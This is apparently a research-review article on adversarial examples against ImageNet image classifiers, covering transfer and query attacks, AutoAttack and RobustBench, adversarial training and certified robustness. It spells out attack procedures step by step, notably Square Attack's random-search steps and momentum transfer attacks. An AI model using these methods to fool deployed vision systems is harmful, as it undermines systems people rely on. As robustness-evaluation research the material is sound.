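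| Attack and budget | No defence | JPEG | Gain from JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65.4 | 60.5 | −4.9 |
| FGSM, 2 | 45.0 | 50.9 | 5.9 |
| FGSM, 4 | 34.6 | 40.1 | 5.5 |
| FGSM, 8 | 25.3 | 28.7 | 3.4 |
| Iterative FGSM, 2 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 2.3 |
| Iterative FGSM, 3 | 55.8 | 56.8 | 1.0 |
| Iterative FGSM, 4 | 54.7 | 56.2 | 1.5 |
| Input diversity, 2 | 45.6 | 51.4 | 5.8 |
| Input diversity, 4 | 38.4 | 42.3 | 3.9 |
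| Translation invariance, 2 | 56.1 | 52.9 | −3.2 |
| Translation invariance, 4 | 48.4 | 47.0 | −1.4 |

Under iterative FGSM at budget 4, the network with JPEG scores higher in the black-box test than in the gray-box test, but JPEG contributes much less to the score. In the black-box test, the network scores 56.2% with JPEG and 54.7% without it, a gain of 1.5 points. In the gray-box test, it scores 50.0% with JPEG and 9.5% without it, a gain of about 40 points. Without the undefended score for comparison, JPEG would look like a strong defence in the black-box test, because the network with JPEG scores only 4.3 points below its accuracy on clean images.

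Guo and colleagues claim to eliminate 90% of black-box attacks, but such a figure can include many attacks that would fail without any defence. In the same results, 86% of the transferred iterative attacks at budget 4 fail with JPEG and 84% fail with no defence, measured as a share of the undefended network's clean accuracy, which is the measure that fits their claim.

This doesn't prove that quilting contributed as little in 2017. Guo and colleagues used somewhat larger perturbations, roughly 6/255, and in the table above FGSM reduces the undefended network's accuracy to 25–35% at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. If their undefended network did similarly, the transformations accounted for a good part of the accuracy they reported against FGSM. But baselines vary too much between papers to assume this. The second Inception v3 of Kurakin and colleagues kept 48% accuracy under FGSM at 16/255, about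 twice what Zhang and Gao measured at half that budget.

A retrained defence needs two controls because both its weights and its input differ from the source network's. Testing a second ordinary network, trained from a new random start, would show how much accuracy remains under the attack when only the weights change. Testing the retrained network on the attacked images without the transformation would show how much the retraining alone contributes.

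Under iterative FGSM, the undefended network's accuracy doesn't fall as the perturbation budget grows from 2 to 4. The extra perturbation went in directions that affected only the ResNet-v2-101. Zhang and Gao left DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner out of this experiment because such small perturbations rarely transfer. This was sensible, since almost any network would have scored well against those attacks.

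### Attacks built to transfer

The advice to use one-step attacks for transfer was soon out of date, because researchers found ways to keep iterative attacks from overfitting to the source. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) adds a running total of past gradients:

*g*ₙ₊₁ = *μ* · *g*ₙ + ∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₙ, *y*) / ‖∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₙ, *y*)‖₁,  *x*ₙ₊₁ = Clip(*x*ₙ + *α* · sign(*g*ₙ₊₁))

When the decay factor *μ* is 1, every past gradient counts equally. If a pixel's scaled gradient is 3 at the first step and −1 at the second, iterative FGSM moves the pixel up and then back down. The momentum attack moves it up twice, because the sum, 2, is still positive. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) attributes the momentum attack's better transfer to this steadier direction. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019),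 the momentum attack's success levels off as the number of steps grows, while iterative FGSM's declines.

The attacker can also use several source networks at once. In the two-pixel example, the two classifiers' average score is 3.5*x*₁ + 3.5*x*₂ − 2.5, and DeepFool's perturbation for this average is (−0.143, −0.143). It moves the input to the boundaries of both classifiers, and would do the same for any third classifier that gives the original input a score of 1 and has weights that add up to 7.

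The winning entries in both attack tracks of the NIPS 2017 contest combined momentum with averaging across networks. The untargeted entry took ten steps against the weighted average of eight networks' logits. Four of these networks were adversarially trained, three of them by the ensemble method. This attack was close to white-box against a contest defence built on one of those public networks.

Input diversity and translation invariance work on the image instead. With input diversity, the attacker randomly resizes and pads the image before some of the gradient computations, as Xie and colleagues' defence does before classification. With translation invariance, the attacker wants a perturbation that also works on slightly shifted copies of the image, and approximates this by blurring the gradient before taking its sign. Both methods resemble EOT, except that the attacker chooses the random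 transformations without knowing what the defence does. A perturbation that still works after many changes to the image is also more likely to work on a different network.

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reproduces leading defences and official baselines from the contest and reports average success rates of 66.4% for the momentum attack and 73.0% when input diversity is added. The momentum attack's average combines success rates of 95–99% against three of the six systems, presumably the baselines, with rates of 15–47% against the other three. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* reports an average success rate of 82% against eight ImageNet defences by transfer alone.

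In Zhang and Gao's experiment, by contrast, the translation-invariant attack transferred worse than plain FGSM. They suggest that translation invariance helps only when the source and tested networks rely on different parts of the picture, and their two ResNets may have been too alike. They also used smaller budgets than the original work's 8 and 16, which they rejected as visible, although they ran FGSM at 8. The strength of a transfer attack therefore depends on the pair of networks and the budget, so a defence paper that reports only one such attack may have used one that is weak for its pair.

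### Query attacks and masked gradients

Bhambri, Muku and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models*, describe several ways to attack a network through queries alone. An attack called ZOO estimates each entry of the gradient from two queries:

∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ ≈ (*f*(*x* + *h*·*e*ᵢ) − *f*(*x* − *h*·*e*ᵢ)) / 2*h*

Here *f* is a loss computed from the returned probabilities, and *e*ᵢ changes only pixel value *i*. Estimating a full gradient takes many queries, so ZOO picks pixel values at random and updates the image as it goes.

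Opt-Attack needs only the predicted label. For a direction *θ*, it defines *g*(*θ*) as the distance from the original image to the nearest misclassified image in that direction. It finds this distance with a coarse search, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains it. In the two-pixel example, *g* is 0.33 when the attacker lowers only *x*₁, 0.25 when the attacker lowers only *x*₂, and 0.20 along (−0.6, −0.8). The label changes abruptly from "cat" to "dog", but *g* usually changes smoothly with the direction, so the attacker can estimate the slope of *g* from small random changes to *θ* and turn towards shorter distances.

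Another attack in the survey targets systems that return only the few highest-scoring classes. It starts from an image of the class the attacker wants and moves it towards the original image, keeping that class on the returned list. Bhambri and colleagues report success rates of at least 90% against Inception v3 in this setting and in two others, one where queries are limited and one where the system returns labels without scores.

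Gradient masking can defeat black-box attacks too. ZOO estimates the same gradient that a white-box attacker would compute, so both get zero against a defence that rounds pixel values.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, avoid slopes altogether. Their attack tries large random changes and keeps those that help. For an L-infinity budget *ε* it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each colour value up or down by *ε* at random.
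2. Choose a square at a random position. At first it covers 5% of the image, which is about 50 by 50 pixels at ResNet-50's input size.
3. For each of the three colours, add 2*ε* or −2*ε* to the whole square, then clip to the budget. Every value in the square now lies *ε* above or *ε* below the original, unless it has hit the end of the pixel scale.
4. Query the system and compute how far the true class's score is ahead of the highest other score. Keep the change if this lead has shrunk, and discard it otherwise.
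5. Repeat until the label changes or the queries run out. With 10,000 queries, the attacker halves the square's area eight times on a fixed schedule, down to about 3 by 3 pixels.

Square changes work well against networks whose first layers apply small square filters across the image, because a filter's output can change most when all the pixels it covers are changed. A 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete positions of a 3 by 3 filter, a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14, and a line of 36 pixels contains none. On an ordinary ResNet-50, an attack using squares with one sign per colour needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels with independent signs.

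Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, with a limit of 10,000 queries and a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. It failed on 0.3% of images for Inception v3 and on none for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The median number of queries was 24 for Inception v3, 11 for ResNet-50 and 1 for VGG-16, so the random stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successful attacks on VGG-16. The budget was about three times the usual 4/255, and the networks had no defence.

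In the two-pixel example, random search can defeat the rounding defence even though the gradient at the starting image is zero. With *ε* = 0.16, each of the two values can move up or down by the full budget, which gives four combinations. Lowering both values fools the system, as it did with BPDA. An attacker who tries the combinations at random finds this one in four queries on average.

The evidence on real gradient masking comes from small images. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that had been trained to resist L-infinity attacks, using an L2 budget of 2.5. PGD, run from 100 random starting points, left 36.0% accuracy, and Square Attack left 2.4%. SignHunter, another black-box attack with the same limit of 10,000 queries, left 94.9%. The network would have seemed almost fully robust if SignHunter had been the only attack tried.

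Benchmarks that use query attacks can also overstate robustness, as *Random Logit Scaling* shows. This defence multiplies all the returned logits by the same positive number, which never changes which logit is highest, so every adversarial example that existed before the defence still exists. But if the factor changes from query to query, the comparison in step 4 of Square Attack no longer shows whether the true class's lead shrank. The defence can therefore raise the benchmark score although the network is exactly as robust as before. An attack that uses only labels isn't affected.

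### Source networks with defences of their own

Transfer tests nearly always used undefended source networks, even when the tested network had a defence. Fenaux and colleagues examined how this choice affects the results. For ImageNet, they took 21 defended networks from RobustBench, a public collection, and used three as sources and 17 as targets. They added eight undefended sources and 68 undefended targets. Nine attacks, most designed to transfer, altered 5,000 validation images by at most 4/255. The table gives percentage error rates averaged over attacks and targets.

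| Source networks | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 24.2 | 28.3 |
| Undefended | 57.4 | 30.0 |
| Least robust defended network | 29.6 | 31.8 |
| Median defended network | 32.4 | 32.6 |
| Most robust defended network | 32.0 | 32.7 |

Images from undefended sources raised the error of defended targets by only 1.7 points, which makes the defences look almost impenetrable. Images from the median defended source raised it by 4.2 points. The most damaging attack added 3.7 points when the source was undefended and 8.2 points when it was defended. The source's robustness mattered little, a result that Fenaux and colleagues checked more closely on CIFAR-10.

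The black-box tests of Guo and colleagues had the same mismatch between an ordinary source network and retrained targets. An attacker could have retrained a source network on quilted images too. The new results suggest this would have worked better, but they come from a collection known mainly for robust training, and nobody has shown that transformation defences behave the same way.

The choice of attack made an even larger difference. On the 68 undefended targets, with undefended sources, SSAH raised the error by 1.6 points and Admix raised it by 46.9. An experimenter who used only SSAH would find that an undefended network keeps 74% accuracy. AutoAttack, the set of attacks that RobustBench uses for its white-box tests, raised the error by 27.0 points, so a strong white-box attack doesn't necessarily transfer well.

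Fenaux and colleagues also argue that a defender can benefit from hiding whether the target has a defence, if attackers do best when their source model matches the target. They model this as a game in which the defender may sometimes use an undefended network to keep the attacker guessing. The benefit on ImageNet is tiny, however, so the result is weak support for relying on secrecy. When the attacker can choose among all nine attacks, announcing the defence lowers the defender's accuracy by 0.18 points, and to gain those points the defender would have to run an undefended network about 12% of the time.

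### The claim that a score supports

A low black-box score is stronger evidence that a defence is weak than a high score is that it is robust. If an image within the perturbation budget fools the system, it is an adversarial example, however the attacker found it. A high score may mean only that the attacker used the wrong source networks, a weak attack or too few queries.

A network trained with ensemble adversarial training can resist transferred adversarial images and still fail under direct attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports ImageNet networks that better withstand images transferred from networks that took no part in their training. But when Guo and colleagues attacked a network of this kind directly with iterative FGSM and DeepFool, it failed on nearly all images. Its resistance to transfer may well have been real, but it was weak evidence about whether adversarial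 examples existed close to the images.

A black-box result supports a claim only about the source networks, attacks, perturbation budgets and query limits that were tested. In Zhang and Gao's data, JPEG compression at quality 75 raised a ResNet-v2-50's accuracy from 54.7% to 56.2% on images made by iterative FGSM at 4/255 against a ResNet-v2-101. A broader claim that JPEG withstands black-box attacks would need results from source networks that also use compression, from several attacks built to transfer, and from query attacks that use scores and labels. Each result would also need to be compared with the undefended network's accuracy under the same attack.

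## How robust are ImageNet classifiers under the tests used in 2026?

A white-box test has replaced the table of results for FGSM, iterative FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The attacker has the model's weights, computes gradients for the whole system and may change each pixel value by at most 4/255. The usual attack is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. A year later, they and several colleagues introduced RobustBench, a public leaderboard for the results. An ordinary ResNet-50 labels no images correctly under this test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's best ImageNet entry labels 62.12% of images correctly under attack and 78.80% without an attack.

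### AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, and each builds on an older idea.

| Part | What it inherits | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | the projected steps of PGD | sets its own step size |
| APGD with the DLR loss | PGD's steps and a gap between logits, as in Carlini-Wagner | removes the effect of the logit scale |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) | DeepFool's flat approximation of the boundary | pulls the image back towards the original at every step |
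| Square Attack | random search | needs no gradient |

PGD can fail simply because the experimenter chose a poor step size. Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size as it runs, so nobody has to tune it for each network. It starts with a large step and tests at set checkpoints whether the loss is still rising. If not, it halves the step and returns to the best image found so far.

The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) deals with the problem that Carlini and Wagner found in defensive distillation, where very large logits flattened the softmax. For an image with true class *y*, the attacker maximises

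DLR = −(*Z*ᵧ − max{*Z*ᵢ : *i* ≠ *y*}) / (*Z*₍₁₎ − *Z*₍₃₎)

where *Z*₍₁₎ and *Z*₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 10, 7 and 2 and the first belongs to the true class, the loss is −3/8. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −3/8, so a defence gains nothing by inflating them. In the standard version, both the DLR attack and FAB aim in turn at the nine highest-ranked wrong classes.

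AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images that survived the previous ones. An image counts as correct only if it survives all four, so a network's measured accuracy can be lower than its accuracy under any single attack. Skipping the images that have already failed also saves computation. Scionis and colleagues counted forward and backward passes on ImageNet and found an average of 2,794 per image for a network with 27.7% robust accuracy and 5,347 for one with 53.9%. Both averages work out to roughly 10,000 passes per surviving image, so a more robust network takes longer to test. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) needed 5.4 hours on one H100 graphics card to run AutoAttack on 1,000 images for a large current network.

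### What RobustBench leaves out

RobustBench accepts a network only if its input gradients are generally non-zero, it always gives the same output for the same image, and it classifies without an optimisation loop. Most of the 2017 input transformations fail at least one condition. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction fail the gradient condition. Cropping, quilting, random resizing and pixel deflection are random, so the output can vary for the same image. Total variance minimisation is also random, and it uses an optimisation loop.

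The guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues would qualify because it is differentiable and not random, but Athalye and Carlini had already broken it at the same budget.

These conditions exist because AutoAttack does not adapt to a defence. For example, it badly overstated the robustness of the random transformations that Sitawarin and colleagues tuned. A leaderboard that accepted such defences would rank some of them by how poorly AutoAttack suited them. An excluded transformation may still be useful, but this test can't measure it. The conditions don't rule out every form of gradient masking, so the maintainers also record a lower accuracy for an admitted network when someone finds a stronger attack on it.

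### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Nearly all the ImageNet entries owe their robustness to adversarial training. Where ordinary training minimises the loss on clean images, adversarial training looks for weights *θ* that minimise the loss on the worst image within the budget:

min over *θ* of E[ max over ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) ]

The inner maximization is an attack, usually a few steps of PGD, which the experimenter must rerun for every batch because the weights keep changing. With *K* attack steps, each update needs *K* + 1 backward passes instead of one.

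In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues limited the computation needed by training an Inception v3 on one-step attacks, but the network withstood only one-step attacks, not iterative ones. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Xie, Wu and colleagues instead used 30 steps of PGD per update. Training a ResNet-152 this way took 52 hours on 128 graphics cards. With extra layers that smooth its internal features, their network kept 42.6% accuracy under 2,000 steps of PGD at 16/255. This figure is not comparable with untargeted results because the attacks were targeted at randomly chosen classes.

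The same year, Shafahi and colleagues presented a method that needs less computation in *Adversarial Training for Free!* The backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also supply the input gradient with almost no extra computation. They used these gradients to update the weights and the perturbation together, repeated this several times on each batch, and went through the training data proportionally fewer times.

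In *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter returned to a single FGSM step but started it from a random point within the budget. With other standard ways of speeding up training, they reached 43% accuracy under PGD at 2/255 on ImageNet in 12 hours, compared with 50 hours for the "free" method. They also described how a network trained with a single step can suddenly lose almost all its resistance to PGD during training while still doing well against FGSM. This is gradient masking, and monitoring training with FGSM alone would miss it.

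Later gains came largely from newer architectures and longer training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) worked with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and with vision transformers. Both normally begin by dividing the image into coarse patches, and vision transformers then learn how the patches relate. Singh and colleagues replaced that first stage with a few ordinary convolutional layers, started from existing weights trained on clean images, and used only two APGD steps per update.

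The table gives RobustBench's figures in per cent for some landmarks and recent leaders. The robust accuracies are for 5,000 validation images at 4/255.

| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.5 | 0.0 |
| 2020 | ResNet-50, Wong and colleagues | 55.6 | 26.2 |
| 2020 | ResNet-50, Salman and colleagues, trained with PGD | 64.0 | 35.0 |
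| 2023 | ConvNeXt-L, Singh and colleagues | 77.0 | 57.7 |
| 2023 | Swin-L transformer, Liu and colleagues | 78.9 | 59.6 |
| 2024 | MixedNUTS, Bai and colleagues | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| 2024 | MeanSparse Swin-L, Amini and colleagues | 78.8 | 62.1 |

MixedNUTS combines the outputs of a robust classifier and a more accurate one. MeanSparse needs no new adversarial training. Amini and colleagues applied it to Liu and colleagues' Swin-L by adding an operation that replaces any internal value close to its average with that average. This removes small disturbances before they can build up, and robust accuracy rose by 2.6 points.

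That operation is flat for values near the average, so its gradient there is zero. The network as a whole still has useful gradients, which is why RobustBench can admit it. But a fixed attack may work less well on it than on an ordinary adversarially trained network, which could account for part of the 2.6 points. Even without those points, the leader's robust accuracy would be about 1.7 times that of the PGD-trained ResNet-50 from 2020. Bunzel notes that the most recent model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leader there in 2026 may not be the best network anyone has trained.

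### The cost in ordinary accuracy

RobustBench doesn't show how accurate each network would have been without adversarial training. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of the benchmark's 30 ImageNet entries with that of ordinary classifiers. The entries average 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% robust accuracy. The measured loss in clean accuracy depends heavily on which ordinary classifier is used for comparison.

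| Reference | Its accuracy | Average difference, 30 robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary classifier | 91.0% | −17.9 points |
| Median ordinary classifier | 82.6% | −9.5 points |
| Same architecture, ordinary training | 83.1% (median) | −8.5 points |

Comparing the robust networks with the best classifier does not isolate the accuracy lost to robustness, because they differ in other ways too. The 91.0% belongs to CoCa, a 2022 model trained on billions of images from outside ImageNet, whereas Bunzel counts 29 of the 30 robust networks as using no extra data. He also gives 91.0% as the best accuracy without extra data, so the leaderboard he used must have mislabelled CoCa's training.

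The architecture-matched figure is the closest estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. It may still be too low, because for many networks Bunzel used weights from an early training recipe, and better recipes exist for the same architectures. Individual differences range from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 20.5. The largest loss is for the fast-trained ResNet-50 in the table above, which scores 55.6%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary version in Bunzel's source.

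More robust entries are generally no less accurate on clean images. The ten most robust average 77.9% clean accuracy, nearly five points above the average for all 30. Average clean accuracy rose from 60.3% for entries published in 2020 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. Better architectures and training raised both clean and robust accuracy, so comparing entries hides the trade-off between the two that appears when networks of the same design differ only in their training.

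The wider comparison may still be the relevant one for someone choosing a classifier. The leading entry mislabels 21.2% of unaltered images, compared with 9.0% for the best ordinary classifier. Whether the extra errors are worth accepting depends on how often the system will be attacked.

### Rankings under other budgets and norms

Dong and colleagues were among the first to test many ImageNet defences under a single protocol. In their 2019 benchmark, adversarial training with PGD gave the most robust networks. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction improved little on an undefended network, while randomized defences held up comparatively well against query-based attacks. Liu, Dong and colleagues later tested 55 ImageNet models in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), again reporting whole robustness curves. They found that adversarial training helped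 transformers especially, and that for a given architecture there was a trade-off between resistance to attacks and resistance to natural changes such as blur or bad weather.

Scionis and colleagues object that the current standard tests only one perturbation budget and that nobody knows how far AutoAttack is from the strongest possible attack. To address the second objection, they built sets of minimum-norm attacks. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds computation where it brings the greatest improvement per pass, averaged over 17 training networks. The largest sets may use 12,000 passes per image.

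On ImageNet, which attack is stronger depends on the norm. At an L2 budget of 3.0, the new sets lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did on all ten networks, by an extra 0.4 to 4.8 points and about 2.2 on average. At the usual L-infinity budget of 4/255, AutoAttack was stronger on eight of the ten networks, by at most 0.9 points, tied on one and weaker on one. These results support the objection for L2. For the figures that RobustBench reports on ImageNet, they give little reason to think that AutoAttack has missed many adversarial examples on networks of this kind.

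Scionis and colleagues also compare the attacks over the whole curve, where their L-infinity set does at least as well as AutoAttack on eight of the ten ImageNet networks. The comparison favours their set in two ways. They measure both against the best result from the pool of attacks from which they chose the set, and that pool does not include AutoAttack. They also had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between its results at ten budgets.

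Testing at a single budget is the more serious problem. A network by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues leads the ten at 4/255, with 53.9% against 53.8% for the next, but it comes fourth over the whole L-infinity curve, behind three networks by Singh and colleagues, and fifth at an L2 budget of 3.0. Those three stay near the top in all four norms that Scionis and colleagues tested, including L0, which counts the changed values, and L1, which adds up the sizes of the changes. Someone who doesn't know which kind of perturbation to expect would do better with one of them, although none is first on the standard test.

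A score for the whole curve gives equal weight to every budget up to the largest that any network in the pool withstands, including budgets that most users would consider irrelevant. The score can also change when someone adds a network to the pool. Scionis and colleagues warn that the new attack sets don't reliably evaluate defences that mask gradients, because the attacks use only gradients. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack to test such defences.

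### Random perturbations

Every score so far counts an image as a failure if a single bad perturbation exists. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measure probabilistic robustness instead, which is the probability that the label stays correct when the perturbation *δ* is random:

PR(*x*) = P( *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* )

The estimate uses 100 random perturbations per image and is averaged over the images that the network labels correctly when unperturbed. The figures below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform random changes of up to 0.03 or 0.12 to each value.

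| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | PR, changes up to 0.03 | PR, changes up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

The ordinary network kept its correct label under 97.6% of small random changes, but AutoAttack found an adversarial example for every image. Adversarial training improved robustness to both random changes and attacks, while training with noise improved only robustness to random changes, called probabilistic robustness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for special methods to improve probabilistic robustness, since adversarial training already provides most of it. However, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by eleven points here, compared with less than one point for training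 with noise.

The evidence on ImageNet is more limited. Zhang and colleagues trained only ResNet-18 networks, on a 50-class subset with 2,500 test images. As on their other six datasets, methods that train on random perturbations left accuracy under AutoAttack near zero. These results don't show how robust the large RobustBench networks are.

Probabilistic robustness is a suitable measure for sensor noise or poor transmission, provided that the random distribution resembles the real disturbance. It is a poor measure of security. If adversarial examples made up 0.1% of the permitted perturbations around an image, 100 random draws would miss them all about 90% of the time, but an attacker with access to the model's gradients would probably find one.

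### Ranking networks without an attack

Wang and colleagues argue that robustness should not be equated with accuracy under a particular attack, because nobody can foresee the attacks and budgets a system will face. Their alternative, Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), is based on the observation that input gradients, which measure how sensitive the loss is to each pixel, tend to be largest along the outlines of objects in a robust network, while the most sensitive pixels in a weaker network are scattered.

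SGA computes one input gradient per image and keeps only the sign of each entry. It then finds the edges in this sign map and compares them with the edges in the photograph. One of its similarity measures is twice the number of shared edge pixels divided by the total number of edge pixels in both maps. If each map has 1,000 edge pixels and 600 coincide, the score is 0.6. The images don't have to be labelled or come from ImageNet. Wang and colleagues used batches of ten photographs of faces or places.

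The test of SGA used 14 ImageNet networks, which form 91 pairs, and measured how often SGA ranked the more robust network in a pair higher. The main reference ranking was based on accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, on images that every network had labelled correctly before the attack. SGA's ranking matched this one on 87% of pairs, for both faces and places, and matched AutoAttack's ranking at 4/255 on 89–90%. Scoring all 14 networks took about 18 seconds.

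PGD and AutoAttack ordered only three of the 91 pairs differently, despite their different budgets and ways of counting. PGD and SGA ordered about twelve differently. On these networks, switching between two strong attacks therefore changed the ranking much less than replacing PGD with SGA, which uses no attack.

SGA's result also depends on which of 4,608 combinations of settings is used. The 87% comes from choosing the settings that spread the scores of the tested networks furthest apart. With settings fixed in advance on other networks, agreement fell to 79% for faces and 81% for places. CLEVER, an older estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, reached 80% and 85% on the same networks. SGA reached 96–97% with settings chosen to match the PGD order, but a user would need to know that order to choose them.

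In a separate group of seven models that link images with text, one model ranked first on ImageNet under PGD but usually fifth under SGA. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two methods may capture different properties, but SGA could equally be wrong, and their test can't distinguish the two explanations. The evidence supports their recommendation to use SGA as a quick first screening before full attacks. However, SGA doesn't give robust accuracy at any budget, and because it relies on a single gradient, its results could be misleading for a defence that masks gradients.

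### Certificates

Robust accuracy measured with attacks is only an upper bound on the true value. A certificate gives a lower bound, because it proves that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the predicted label.

The method that works at ImageNet's scale is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019 in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ* to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. If a noisy copy receives that label with probability at least *p*, where *p* is above one half, the vote stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 length below

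*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

In the two-pixel example, the image (0.5, 0.5) has a score of 1, and the weights have an L2 length of 5. Noise with *σ* = 0.2 changes the score with a standard deviation of 1, so a noisy copy keeps the label "cat" 84.1% of the time. The certified radius is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which equals the length of DeepFool's perturbation, so 0.2 is the exact distance from the image to this linear classifier's decision boundary. For deep networks, there is a gap between the certified radius and the smallest perturbation an attack finds, so the exact distance is unknown.

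Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. They used a diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy of an image before an ordinary classifier labelled it. This kind of purification is hard to evaluate with attacks, but the certificate avoids the problem because its proof uses only how often each label occurs, not gradients.

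The 71% is higher than RobustBench's top score of 62%, but it refers to far smaller perturbations. Changing every value by 4/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of 6.1, about twelve times the certified radius of 0.5. When every value changes by the same amount, that radius covers changes of only up to about a third of one intensity level. It does cover some perturbations that the L-infinity test excludes, such as changing a single value by almost half the scale.

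Smoothing can't simply extend its radius to 6.1. With 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, the radius is at most about 3.8*σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, even if every copy receives the same label. A radius of 6.1 would need a *σ* of about 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would obscure the photograph.

Certified and attack-based results can be compared more closely at an L2 radius of 3.0, where both exist. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified about 13% accuracy, which is a lower bound on their system's true accuracy under attack. The most robust of the ten networks that Scionis and colleagues tested kept 31.3% accuracy under their strongest attack set, which is an upper bound for that network. The first system takes a vote over noisy copies of each image and the second is a single adversarially trained network, so these bounds don't determine which is more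 robust.
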